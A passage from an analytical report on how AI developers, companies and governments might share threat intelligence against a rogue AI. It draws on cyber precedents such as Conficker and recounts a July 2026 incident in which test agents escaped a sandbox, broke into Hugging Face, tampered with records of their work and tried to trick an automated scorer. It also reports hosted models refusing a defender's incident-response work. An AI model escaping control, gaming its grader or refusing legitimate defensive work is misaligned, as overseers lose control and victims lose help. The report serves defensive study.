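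His objection is strongest against a rule that requires good companies to share and lets weak ones benefit without contributing. The Alliance partly addresses this by requiring a minimum contribution, and paying companies for each useful report could also help. Moore and Clayton also noted that antivirus companies had exchanged samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s without ruining their industry. They hoped that the banks, which paid the bills and stood to gain most, would insist on sharing. Large customers of AI companies could use their contracts to require Alder and Birch to exchange warnings.

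### How little each company sees

The case for pooling threat intelligence depends on how much one company would miss alone. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two of the most expensive commercial feeds, looking at the indicators for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track. Only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both feeds. Those that did appeared in the second feed a month later on average. The researchers treated indicators as valid for 360 days, compared with 30 days in some earlier work, so they were more likely to overstate the overlap than to understate it.

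In a simple model where two companies each notice a random tenth of a rogue AI's accounts, they find 19 per cent between them, and only about one in twenty of those accounts is on both lists. An overlap below 5 per cent would therefore suggest that each company sees less than a tenth of the accounts. Nineteen companies that each saw a random tenth could find 86 per cent by pooling their lists. Real vendors do not see random samples, because they have different clients in different places, so each may see its own share of the accounts quite well. Pooling would still be valuable in that case, because neither company can see the other's share at all.

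Vendors have little commercial reason to fix poor coverage. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that poor coverage bothered these customers less than the researchers had expected. The customers mostly wanted to save their analysts' time, so they liked small, well-chosen feeds.

A much larger group does not necessarily detect more threats. During the pandemic, over 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to track criminals exploiting the crisis. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly collected what the industry already knew. The coalition checked the domains that volunteers submitted with VirusTotal and set a high threshold for adding them to its blocklist, which kept false alarms rare but excluded many submissions. Only between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of the domains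 on the list were related to COVID-19, but these were the most useful because fewer of them were already known. Existing systems for detecting abuse had already detected 25.1 per cent of them when the coalition added them, compared with 58.4 per cent of the whole list.

The coalition's filter favoured threats that other people had already recognised, whereas the Alliance's first rule rewarded members for finding new ones. Incumbents facing a rogue AI would feel pressure both to wait for confirmation and to report new threats early. Nobody wants to disconnect paying customers because of one competitor's unconfirmed report, but nobody will have confirmed the earliest signs of a new kind of attacker. Companies could circulate unconfirmed warnings so that others could look for the same pattern, and require confirmation only before anyone shut something down.

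### A government exchange with few contributors

In 2016 the US government created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes machine-readable cyber threat indicators between agencies and companies. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, shows that the service has been unstable.

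| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The collapse in 2022 happened mostly because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them over what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. One cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 accounted for most of that year's recovery. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators available to all participants and 83 per cent of those in a separate collection for federal agencies.

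The totals are also weak evidence of usefulness. In an earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information, even though volume was near its peak. For the 2025 audit, the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, all from the private sector, and they found the service useful. The other 125 did not reply, which is hard to interpret but does not suggest much enthusiasm.

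Participation fell by two-thirds even though the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force throughout the period in the table, which suggests causes other than legal obstacles. The inspectors blamed the agency in charge for doing too little to recruit and keep members. Whatever the causes, legal permission to share and a free system for sharing were not enough to keep most companies and agencies involved.

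### Conficker: blocking a worm's orders

The Conficker worm began to spread between Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch four weeks earlier for the flaw the worm exploited, but one security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 participants in the response, reports that sensors at a research institute were recording about 3,000 intrusion attempts an hour on 20 November and 115,000 an hour by the next morning.

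At first Conficker did little except spread and wait for orders from its unknown author. Each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 domain names a day and tried to contact every one for orders. The author knew the formula and could take command of the machines by registering just one of the names. But researchers soon worked out the formula too. If they could register or block every name before the author registered one, the machines would receive no orders.

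Before the effort against the Conficker worm, FireEye worked with Microsoft and others to register domain names that criminals needed to control an earlier network of hijacked computers. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to continue and the criminals regained control. Support Intelligence, a small firm, started the same way against Conficker, registering 500 names a day with its own money. In late January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*).

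On 3 February, researchers, Microsoft, the FBI, ICANN and the companies that run addresses such as .com and .org met in Atlanta and agreed to work together to block the domain names Conficker generated. ICANN waived its fees. The Chinese authorities agreed to block the names ending in .cn, more readily than the group had expected. By the time Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February, the group had registered every name Conficker would generate for the next ten days. Competing firms pooled the data from infected machines at Georgia Tech, a university they accepted as neutral. China kept its own data, and attempts to exchange it with the United States caused friction.

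The author responded within weeks with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national and other domains. Each infected machine would try only 500 of them, so one unblocked name would reach about 1 per cent of the machines in a day. A name missed from the old lists could have reached them all. The change weakened the author's control over the machines but gave the defenders far more work.

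The group had less than three weeks to win over more than 100 registries, the organisations that manage these domains. Some refused to act without a court order, and Piscitello notes that even a day's delay can hamper the response when the list changes daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority eventually cooperated. Meanwhile, the group missed two or three names on the original lists in March (The Rendon Group gives both figures), which helped the malware's author upgrade nearly a million machines to the new version. At 250 names a day over two months, that is an error rate of no more than about one in 5,000.

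On 1 April the group blocked all the names, and nothing happened. A week later the author delivered an update anyway, because machines with Conficker C could pass files to one another without using domain names. The update installed a spam-sending program and fake antivirus software, then deleted itself in May. The author had released no further version by the time the Rendon study was complete.

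The group contained the worm but never removed most of the infections. In October 2009 about seven million systems still had some version of it, and participants called the cleanup an "absolute failure". The group could find and persuade the hundred or so registries needed to block the domain names, but cleaning the machines required action by millions of owners, many of whom ran pirated copies of Windows and did not install updates. A company would pay to clean its own network, but nobody was paying for the wider cleanup.

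Rivals found it easier to work together because blocking a domain name revealed no trade secrets and most of the core members already knew one another from earlier efforts. Many companies joined with serious worries about helping their competitors, but the quarrels The Rendon Group describes were mostly about publicity and credit for shared work. This informal trust was harder to maintain as the group grew. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some members feared that the worm's author was one of them. Volunteers burned out, and some national registries later stopped blocking Conficker C domain names.

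The defenders may also have been lucky. Some participants thought a determined author would have found a gap and used it. The author did much less with the network than experts had feared, perhaps because of the attention it attracted, so nobody knows how the group would have coped with someone who kept trying.

### What AI developers have agreed to share

The closest equivalent among AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information to share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into models or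 manipulate them. The third is capabilities of concern, such as offensive hacking, autonomous action or help with biological weapons.

These categories mostly fit cases where people attack or misuse AI models. If Birch's tests showed that a new model could copy itself to other computers, that would be a capability of concern. If the model had already done so and Birch had lost track of it, the agreement would cover the model's abilities and the flaw that let it out, but it has no category for escapes. Birch would have to decide for itself whether the agreement covered news of the escape, while its lawyers were probably advising silence.

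In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement, and had used the channel to develop resources against biological and cyber misuse. It didn't give figures for how much each member had contributed or how quickly members had received warnings, so outsiders can't tell whether contributions are as uneven as at the financial centre. A voluntary agreement protects against that less than the Alliance's daily quota does.

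The Forum's membership is also narrow: it includes neither a Chinese developer nor the maker of Grok. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that channels for AI risks should concentrate on meaningful, actionable information instead of volume, and he asked for clearer guidance on what the law lets companies share (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The experience of Automated Indicator Sharing supports his point about volume.

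### Uniting against Chinese copying

In April 2026 the Forum's channel was put to a more commercial use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and it is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale in violation of the stronger model's terms of service. US officials estimate that the practice costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

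This shows that fierce competitors can share information about suspicious customers, which is very close to what Alder would need Birch to share to detect a rogue AI. Someone copying a model might spread their questions over many accounts at several companies, and a rogue AI might rent servers in the same way. The technical methods and personal contacts could be useful in an emergency.

But the companies united against other companies. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) presents the effort as a defence against theft, while an article from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes it as an attempt to curb Chinese competitors. Concern about relative gains usually obstructs cooperation, but it helped here because copying hurts all three companies and benefits their foreign rivals. A rogue AI would threaten Chinese developers too, and a defence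 that excluded them would leave a large part of the world's computing power unsearched. Those developers would also have reason to distrust a first warning of a rogue AI that came through the channel American companies had been using against them.

The three companies were cautious even with money at stake and a common opponent. FDD blames uncertainty about antitrust law. It also reports that in February 2026 the US government had no timeline for the AI information sharing centre it had proposed the previous July.

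### Lending defenders the strongest models

AI developers can also help defenders by giving them early access to models that are good at hacking. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber. Meserole says both let trusted security specialists find and fix vulnerabilities faster and improve their tools for responding to attacks. The programmes are also meant to support organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

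Such programmes avoid much of the awkwardness of sharing between rivals. Anthropic doesn't have to show OpenAI anything to help a water company, and each developer gains customers and goodwill. The programmes also fit Christiano's suggestion that aligned AI should remove easy opportunities, such as unpatched software, before a rogue AI can exploit them. Some of the benefit goes to the weakest defenders, who matter most for containment. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially exposed, because automation will make it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore.

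After a flaw is found, the repair still has to be installed. The repair for the Conficker flaw existed before the worm did, but millions of computers caught it anyway. A model that finds thousands of new flaws could leave a small water company further behind unless it also helps install the repairs. The developer also decides whom to trust, and an American company is unlikely to choose a Chinese ministry or a close competitor. If the rogue AI descended from the model the defenders were using, they would have to question whether their own copies were safe.

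### If the attacker were a rogue AI

The response to Conficker is encouraging because defenders found that the worm's author depended on domain names, which a manageable number of organisations controlled. A rogue AI might have a similar weakness, because a large model needs specialised chips, and a fairly small number of cloud companies and governments own most of them. Alder and Birch would then be in the registries' position, and could deny the rogue computing power by refusing to rent it servers. But Conficker's author found a way around the domain names in weeks, and a rogue AI would look for other sources of computing power, such as hijacked machines or servers in a country that declined to take part.

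A rogue AI would probably also adapt faster than Conficker's author, who followed the defenders' public work closely and used an encryption method about two months after its designers published it. A rogue AI could read every public report within minutes, and might get into a mailing list as large as the Conficker group's. Indicators would also go out of date quickly if it could easily rent new servers and rewrite its tools. Descriptions of its behaviour would stay useful longer, but they take more time to write and reveal more about what the sender can see.

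The existing delays would be dangerous against a rogue AI. Rival take-down companies left phishing sites up for an extra five days, and commercial vendors reported the same indicator a month apart. Some of this delay comes from habit and could shrink in an emergency, as it did in February 2009. Nine days after its first large meeting, the Conficker group was ten days ahead of the worm. By then, however, the worm had been spreading for more than two months.

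Most threat intelligence also concerns somebody else's malicious program, so sharing it doesn't embarrass the firm that reports it, whereas Birch might be reporting on its own product. Microsoft was in a partly similar position in 2009, since the worm exploited a flaw in Windows, and Microsoft still led the response. But it had already published the flaw and a fix, and everyone blamed the worm's author for the attack. Birch would be revealing a problem that nobody else knew about, and there would be no criminal to share the blame.

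## The July 2026 intrusion and how companies responded

In July 2026 OpenAI was in the position imagined for Birch, because its own models were attacking another company. During an internal test, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) left the closed environment where OpenAI was running them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each company noticed part of the problem, but they realized it was the same problem only when they compared evidence.

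### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, no model had solved 198 of the tasks before. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, did some. The agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took login credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

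OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, by Fortune reporter Forlini (2026), describes their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer.

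The agents had separate tasks and nobody had told them to work together, but within hours hundreds of them were using a method one of them had discovered. They all came from one developer, so this is weak evidence about whether Alder's AI would cooperate with Birch's. But it suggests that a rogue AI's copies might share information much faster than the companies trying to stop them.

These agents only partly fit the definition of a rogue AI. They acted against OpenAI's wishes, got around its controls and tampered with records of their own work. However, while they tried to deceive the scorer, OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test once it knew what they were doing.

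### Nine days to identify the source

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its systems | Does not know |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible | Does not know |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | Continues its investigation | Receives an alert about its own research systems and begins to stop the test |
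| 20 | Recognises credentials that OpenAI has found | Tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | Says it sees no malicious intent | Announces its responsibility publicly |

The companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intruder took them. In its own investigation, it had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The software developer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, calls this his favourite detail (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

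Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and this discovery. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten. For most of that time, OpenAI had not noticed that there was anything to attribute. After the alert of 19 July, attribution took only about a day.

If Hugging Face had already found the server name and had mentioned it during the contact on 17 July, the companies might have solved the case three days sooner. A company attacked by an unknown AI could routinely send such traces to every large developer. Hugging Face doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it could not have used the forum's channel as a member.

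Slow attribution probably added to the clean-up work. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because stray code from the test looked just like tools for hiding an intruder, according to a summary published by SANS, a security training organisation. The summary's author also helped write a longer study that Hugging Face's team reviewed. If the team had known that the intruders came from a test, they might have recognised some of this code.

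The agents also remained active at OpenAI after Hugging Face had removed them from its own systems, and on 19 July they gained much wider control of OpenAI's research systems. They could have attacked another company in the meantime. Even when a victim defends its own network well, someone else may have to stop the attack at its source to protect everyone else.

### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

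The third signal was harder to miss. The agents overloaded the service, and it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's maker, on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Its staff would have had to warn those leaders before the company could warn anyone else. This resembles the internal division that Schweller describes in governments that respond too weakly to a threat, although the cause here seems to have been confusion more than disagreement.

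OpenAI reported the software flaw within a day because security teams have a familiar routine for disclosing flaws, but they had no such routine for a model that behaved strangely. OpenAI now says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it had the evidence, and told the public the next day. This is encouraging, but Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server, so silence might not have protected OpenAI for long. A developer that held all the evidence itself would be more tempted to keep quiet.

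### When a defender's AI refuses to help

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, and wanted to use AI again to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder had left. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The analysis meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

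Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, the team did in hours what would normally take days, and no stolen credentials had to leave the company.

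Anthropic had a recent reason to be strict. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the US government had used export controls in June to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that users could get around Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic released the models again on 30 June with stronger filters. The Stack quotes Anthropic admitting that it deliberately set these filters to catch some requests that were probably harmless.

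Rivalry therefore does not explain the refusals. Hugging Face was a customer asking for help against an attacker that nobody had yet identified. Anthropic's systems erred on the side of blocking, as Anthropic intended. The filters are separate from the main model, so even a model that would otherwise help any victim could not respond to a request that a filter had blocked. If incumbents want their AI systems to help outsiders in an emergency, they have to arrange it beforehand.

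A simple calculation shows why. Let *a* be the chance that someone who submits attack code is an attacker, H the harm from helping an attacker, and L the loss from refusing a defender. A provider that weighs both should help only if

(1 − *a*)L > *a*H.

Suppose H is 100 times L. The provider should refuse unless *a* is below about 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of these users are attackers, it refuses them all, including the 95 per cent who are defenders. Now suppose the provider checks identities, and 90 per cent of defenders pass but only 10 per cent of attackers do. Among those who pass, *a* falls to about 0.6 per cent, so the provider should help them.

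In an emergency, refusing a defender does more damage. If L were ten times larger, the provider should help whenever *a* was below 9 per cent, so it should help even without an identity check. But an attacker can also claim an emergency, so the provider needs to know who the defender is before the crisis starts.

People drew different lessons from the refusals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, praised them because defenders can use them without asking permission. In its own disclosure, however, the company said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves.

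Hugging Face, an American company, used its own copy of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already published. Z.ai did not decide to help and could not have stopped it. Open-weight models could therefore help defenders in rival countries even if their governments refused to speak to each other. But they are equally available to attackers, and Hugging Face initially considered whether an unrestricted open-weight model was behind the intrusion.

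### What the providers changed

Hugging Face sent its complaint to the providers concerned. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, which it had launched in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In August, OpenAI began offering its strongest cyber models through security companies (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). It later announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments, and its partners announced more than 35 products and services that use its models.

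In July, Anthropic already had a programme through which security professionals could apply for fewer interruptions, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic rebuilt the programme in October. The most widely available of its three levels now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to review applications within two days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Hugging Face's complaint may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both been moving towards selective access before the intrusion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

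The attack's main phase lasted three days, so even a two-day wait for approval is long, and the programme mostly helps defenders who apply in advance. SANS's summary makes the same point: "An exception process is not a fallback". A security firm that wants to use the models on a client's behalf needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still get some refusals.

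These programmes also leave some defenders out. According to an earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. Anthropic has good reasons for these rules, but a Chinese cloud company would probably struggle to meet them.

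OpenAI is also expanding a system that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding any. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A new procedure for deciding who 
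makes the call on notifying affected outsiders matters more for joint defence. It provides for notification "where appropriate", which leaves the judgement with OpenAI.

### Investigating together

The two companies then investigated the intrusion together. OpenAI (2026) contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack and hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check OpenAI's findings. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent.

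But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the warnings in May and June or the days when the companies worked out who was responsible. These excluded events matter most for joint defence, and the public account of what OpenAI knew at the time comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI published its findings under some pressure. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Delangue asked OpenAI to release them for the whole industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its systems within about two weeks of its first disclosure. OpenAI's report came a month later and left out both the code and the instructions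 it had given the agents. Other developers would want those instructions to check whether their own models behaved the same way.

The agents had also used accounts at four other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners directly. Sharing such findings more widely could implicate the wrong company. Hugging Face had to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal, a cloud company whose name had come up in the investigation. They had exploited an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. In a faster emergency, other companies might have cut Modal off before anybody corrected the mistake.

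### The August letter

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI's report, a group of companies published an open letter on cyber defence. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) links the letter to concern about AI models that had escaped from tests. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counts nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

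OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is a pledge only in a loose sense. Its signatories ask AI developers to provide access to models, "significant funding" and practical help, especially for hospitals, water companies and others with small budgets. They also ask security companies to share threat intelligence, and governments to coordinate the response to incidents across borders. But the letter specifies no sum or deadline, and it does not require developers to tell anyone if they lose control of a model. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments give reason to doubt such open-ended promises.

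Still, the signatories want help to go first to the defenders with the least money and staff, on whom containment depends. They also ask developers to make AI agents traceable. With a reliable label on each agent, Hugging Face might have learned within hours that the intruders belonged to OpenAI. An agent attempting to escape would try to remove its label, but labels would make an accident like the one in July much easier to trace to its source.

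### Cooperation among three developers

In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on AI safety for several weeks. He said collective safety was more important than first obtaining an exemption from antitrust law, and compared the effort to aviation companies' decades of cooperation on safety. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of his remarks.

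If the work began several weeks before mid-September, it began after the intrusion, which may have prompted it. But Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for slower development of advanced AI, with support from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and the three companies had been sharing information about Chinese copying since April. Lehane's remarks leave unclear what they now exchange. Comparing methods for testing models would be useful, but it would require much less trust than telling a competitor about an escape on the day it happened.

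### What made this case easier

Hugging Face was unusually forgiving. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, but on 21 July Delangue said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was already a customer, and the two companies mostly sell different things. If the agents had broken into Google or Anthropic, OpenAI would have had to compare evidence with a direct competitor whose secrets OpenAI's models had taken.

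The agents were also fairly easy to find. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded failed, and they left plenty of evidence. When the agents issued commands that could have destroyed something in Hugging Face's cloud, they only had the system simulate the result. A rogue AI trying to survive would probably hide more carefully and might destroy the logs that both companies needed.

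No rival government took part either. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, and OpenAI had said a week later that it was an accident during a test. Matching credentials could have shown the ministry where the attack came from, but not whether anybody had ordered it. The best evidence of an accident would have been the agents' own reasoning, which OpenAI would have supplied.

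## Exercises that simulate a rogue AI emergency

Officials and researchers have rehearsed parts of an AI emergency in tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers and talk through their choices as a crisis unfolds. Unlike the July intrusion, these exercises can include a hostile government that might be either the attacker or a partner against the attacker.

### An attack without a known author

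RAND, an American research organisation, designed the exercise closest to the case of a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, each with a different group. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

The exercise opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

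Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, while another had only one official.

Before the players knew who was responsible, their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would regard it as an act of war and want to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

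In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to connect their evidence and remained on good terms. Attribution matters more between hostile states, because a government that blamed the wrong party for nine days could turn the partner it most needed into an enemy.

The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and drones. A country can do most of this alone, so uncertainty about the attacker pushes governments to defend themselves separately, even if they would be willing to cooperate against a rogue AI.

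### How doubt about the culprit delays joint action

An invented example shows how wide the range of doubt can be. Suppose A's government has three options. Cooperating with C is worth 10 if a rogue AI is responsible and −20 if C is. Confronting C is worth 10 if C is responsible and −20 if a rogue AI is. Protecting its own systems and waiting is worth 2 in either case. Let r be the probability, in the judgement of A's officials, that the attacker is a rogue AI. Cooperation is then worth

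10r − 20(1 − r) = 30r − 20,

and confrontation is worth 10 − 30r. Cooperation is the best option only if r is above 73 per cent, and confrontation only if r is below 27 per cent. Anywhere in between, A protects itself and waits.

C's officials have to make the same judgement about A. If A puts the probability of a rogue AI at 80 per cent and C puts it at 60 per cent, joint defence does not begin, although both think a rogue AI is the most likely culprit. The rogue could therefore prevent joint defence by leaving enough false traces to keep one of the two governments in doubt, even if it did not frame anyone convincingly. For the same reason, an attribution laboratory that only A trusted would not be enough.

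Fear of further attacks makes waiting less attractive. RAND's players said uncertainty about what would come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. If waiting is worth −5 in the example instead of 2, A never waits. It cooperates with C if r is above 50 per cent and confronts C if r is below that, so a small error in the evidence could start a conflict between the two countries that most need to work together.

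### Seeking China's help while deterring it

Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, all four groups, one of which was made up entirely of officials, considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis, because diplomats would struggle to set one up in the time the scenario allowed.

But the players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the emergency, and asked for ways to deter it. Each request is sensible on its own, but together they could mean that Chinese leaders received an urgent appeal to help secure networks while American forces moved into position against them. Nobody in the exercise played China, so the players never had to deal with Beijing's reaction.

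A back channel could also fail for technical reasons. One group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by then, so defenders would need a separate, secure way to communicate. Without one, A could not be sure that a message from C really came from C.

Many players doubted that any response would work against agents that had already spread so far. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players in every group argued that defending against such attacks would require AI, which partly supports the incumbency claim. But they wanted plans for developing and deploying defensive AI quickly, which suggests they did not expect to have a strong enough defender ready.

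The players also realised how much the government would depend on companies. Most AI specialists work in the private sector, and the government could learn little about the rogue AI's behaviour unless the owners of affected networks shared what they saw. Even shutting down dangerous robots would require help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign.

### European officials and a developer they had backed

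European exercises examined this dependence more closely. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute.

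In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. The attackers are human, but officials would need much the same things from companies and allies if FlowGPT itself had gone rogue.

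They mainly needed information from the developer. They had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on whatever its developer chose to tell them, which might be biased. They wanted independent technical staff, and saw public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

Government support for the developer created another difficulty, because acting against the company meant damaging a strategic asset and admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. If Birch were a national champion, its government might therefore also want to keep an escape quiet. Alder could not count on officials in B or C to make Birch tell the truth.

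The officials debated whether to share threat intelligence only with small groups of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it narrowly lowers the risk that an adversary will misuse it. But a rogue AI could survive in any country that wasn't warned, so the case for wide sharing is stronger against a rogue AI than against ordinary criminals. The officials also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly.

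Participants spent much of their time deciding whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence. For example, a hospital can act on a message that names the software to disconnect, but can do little with news that AI-enabled attacks are increasing.

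### When other people play the rival

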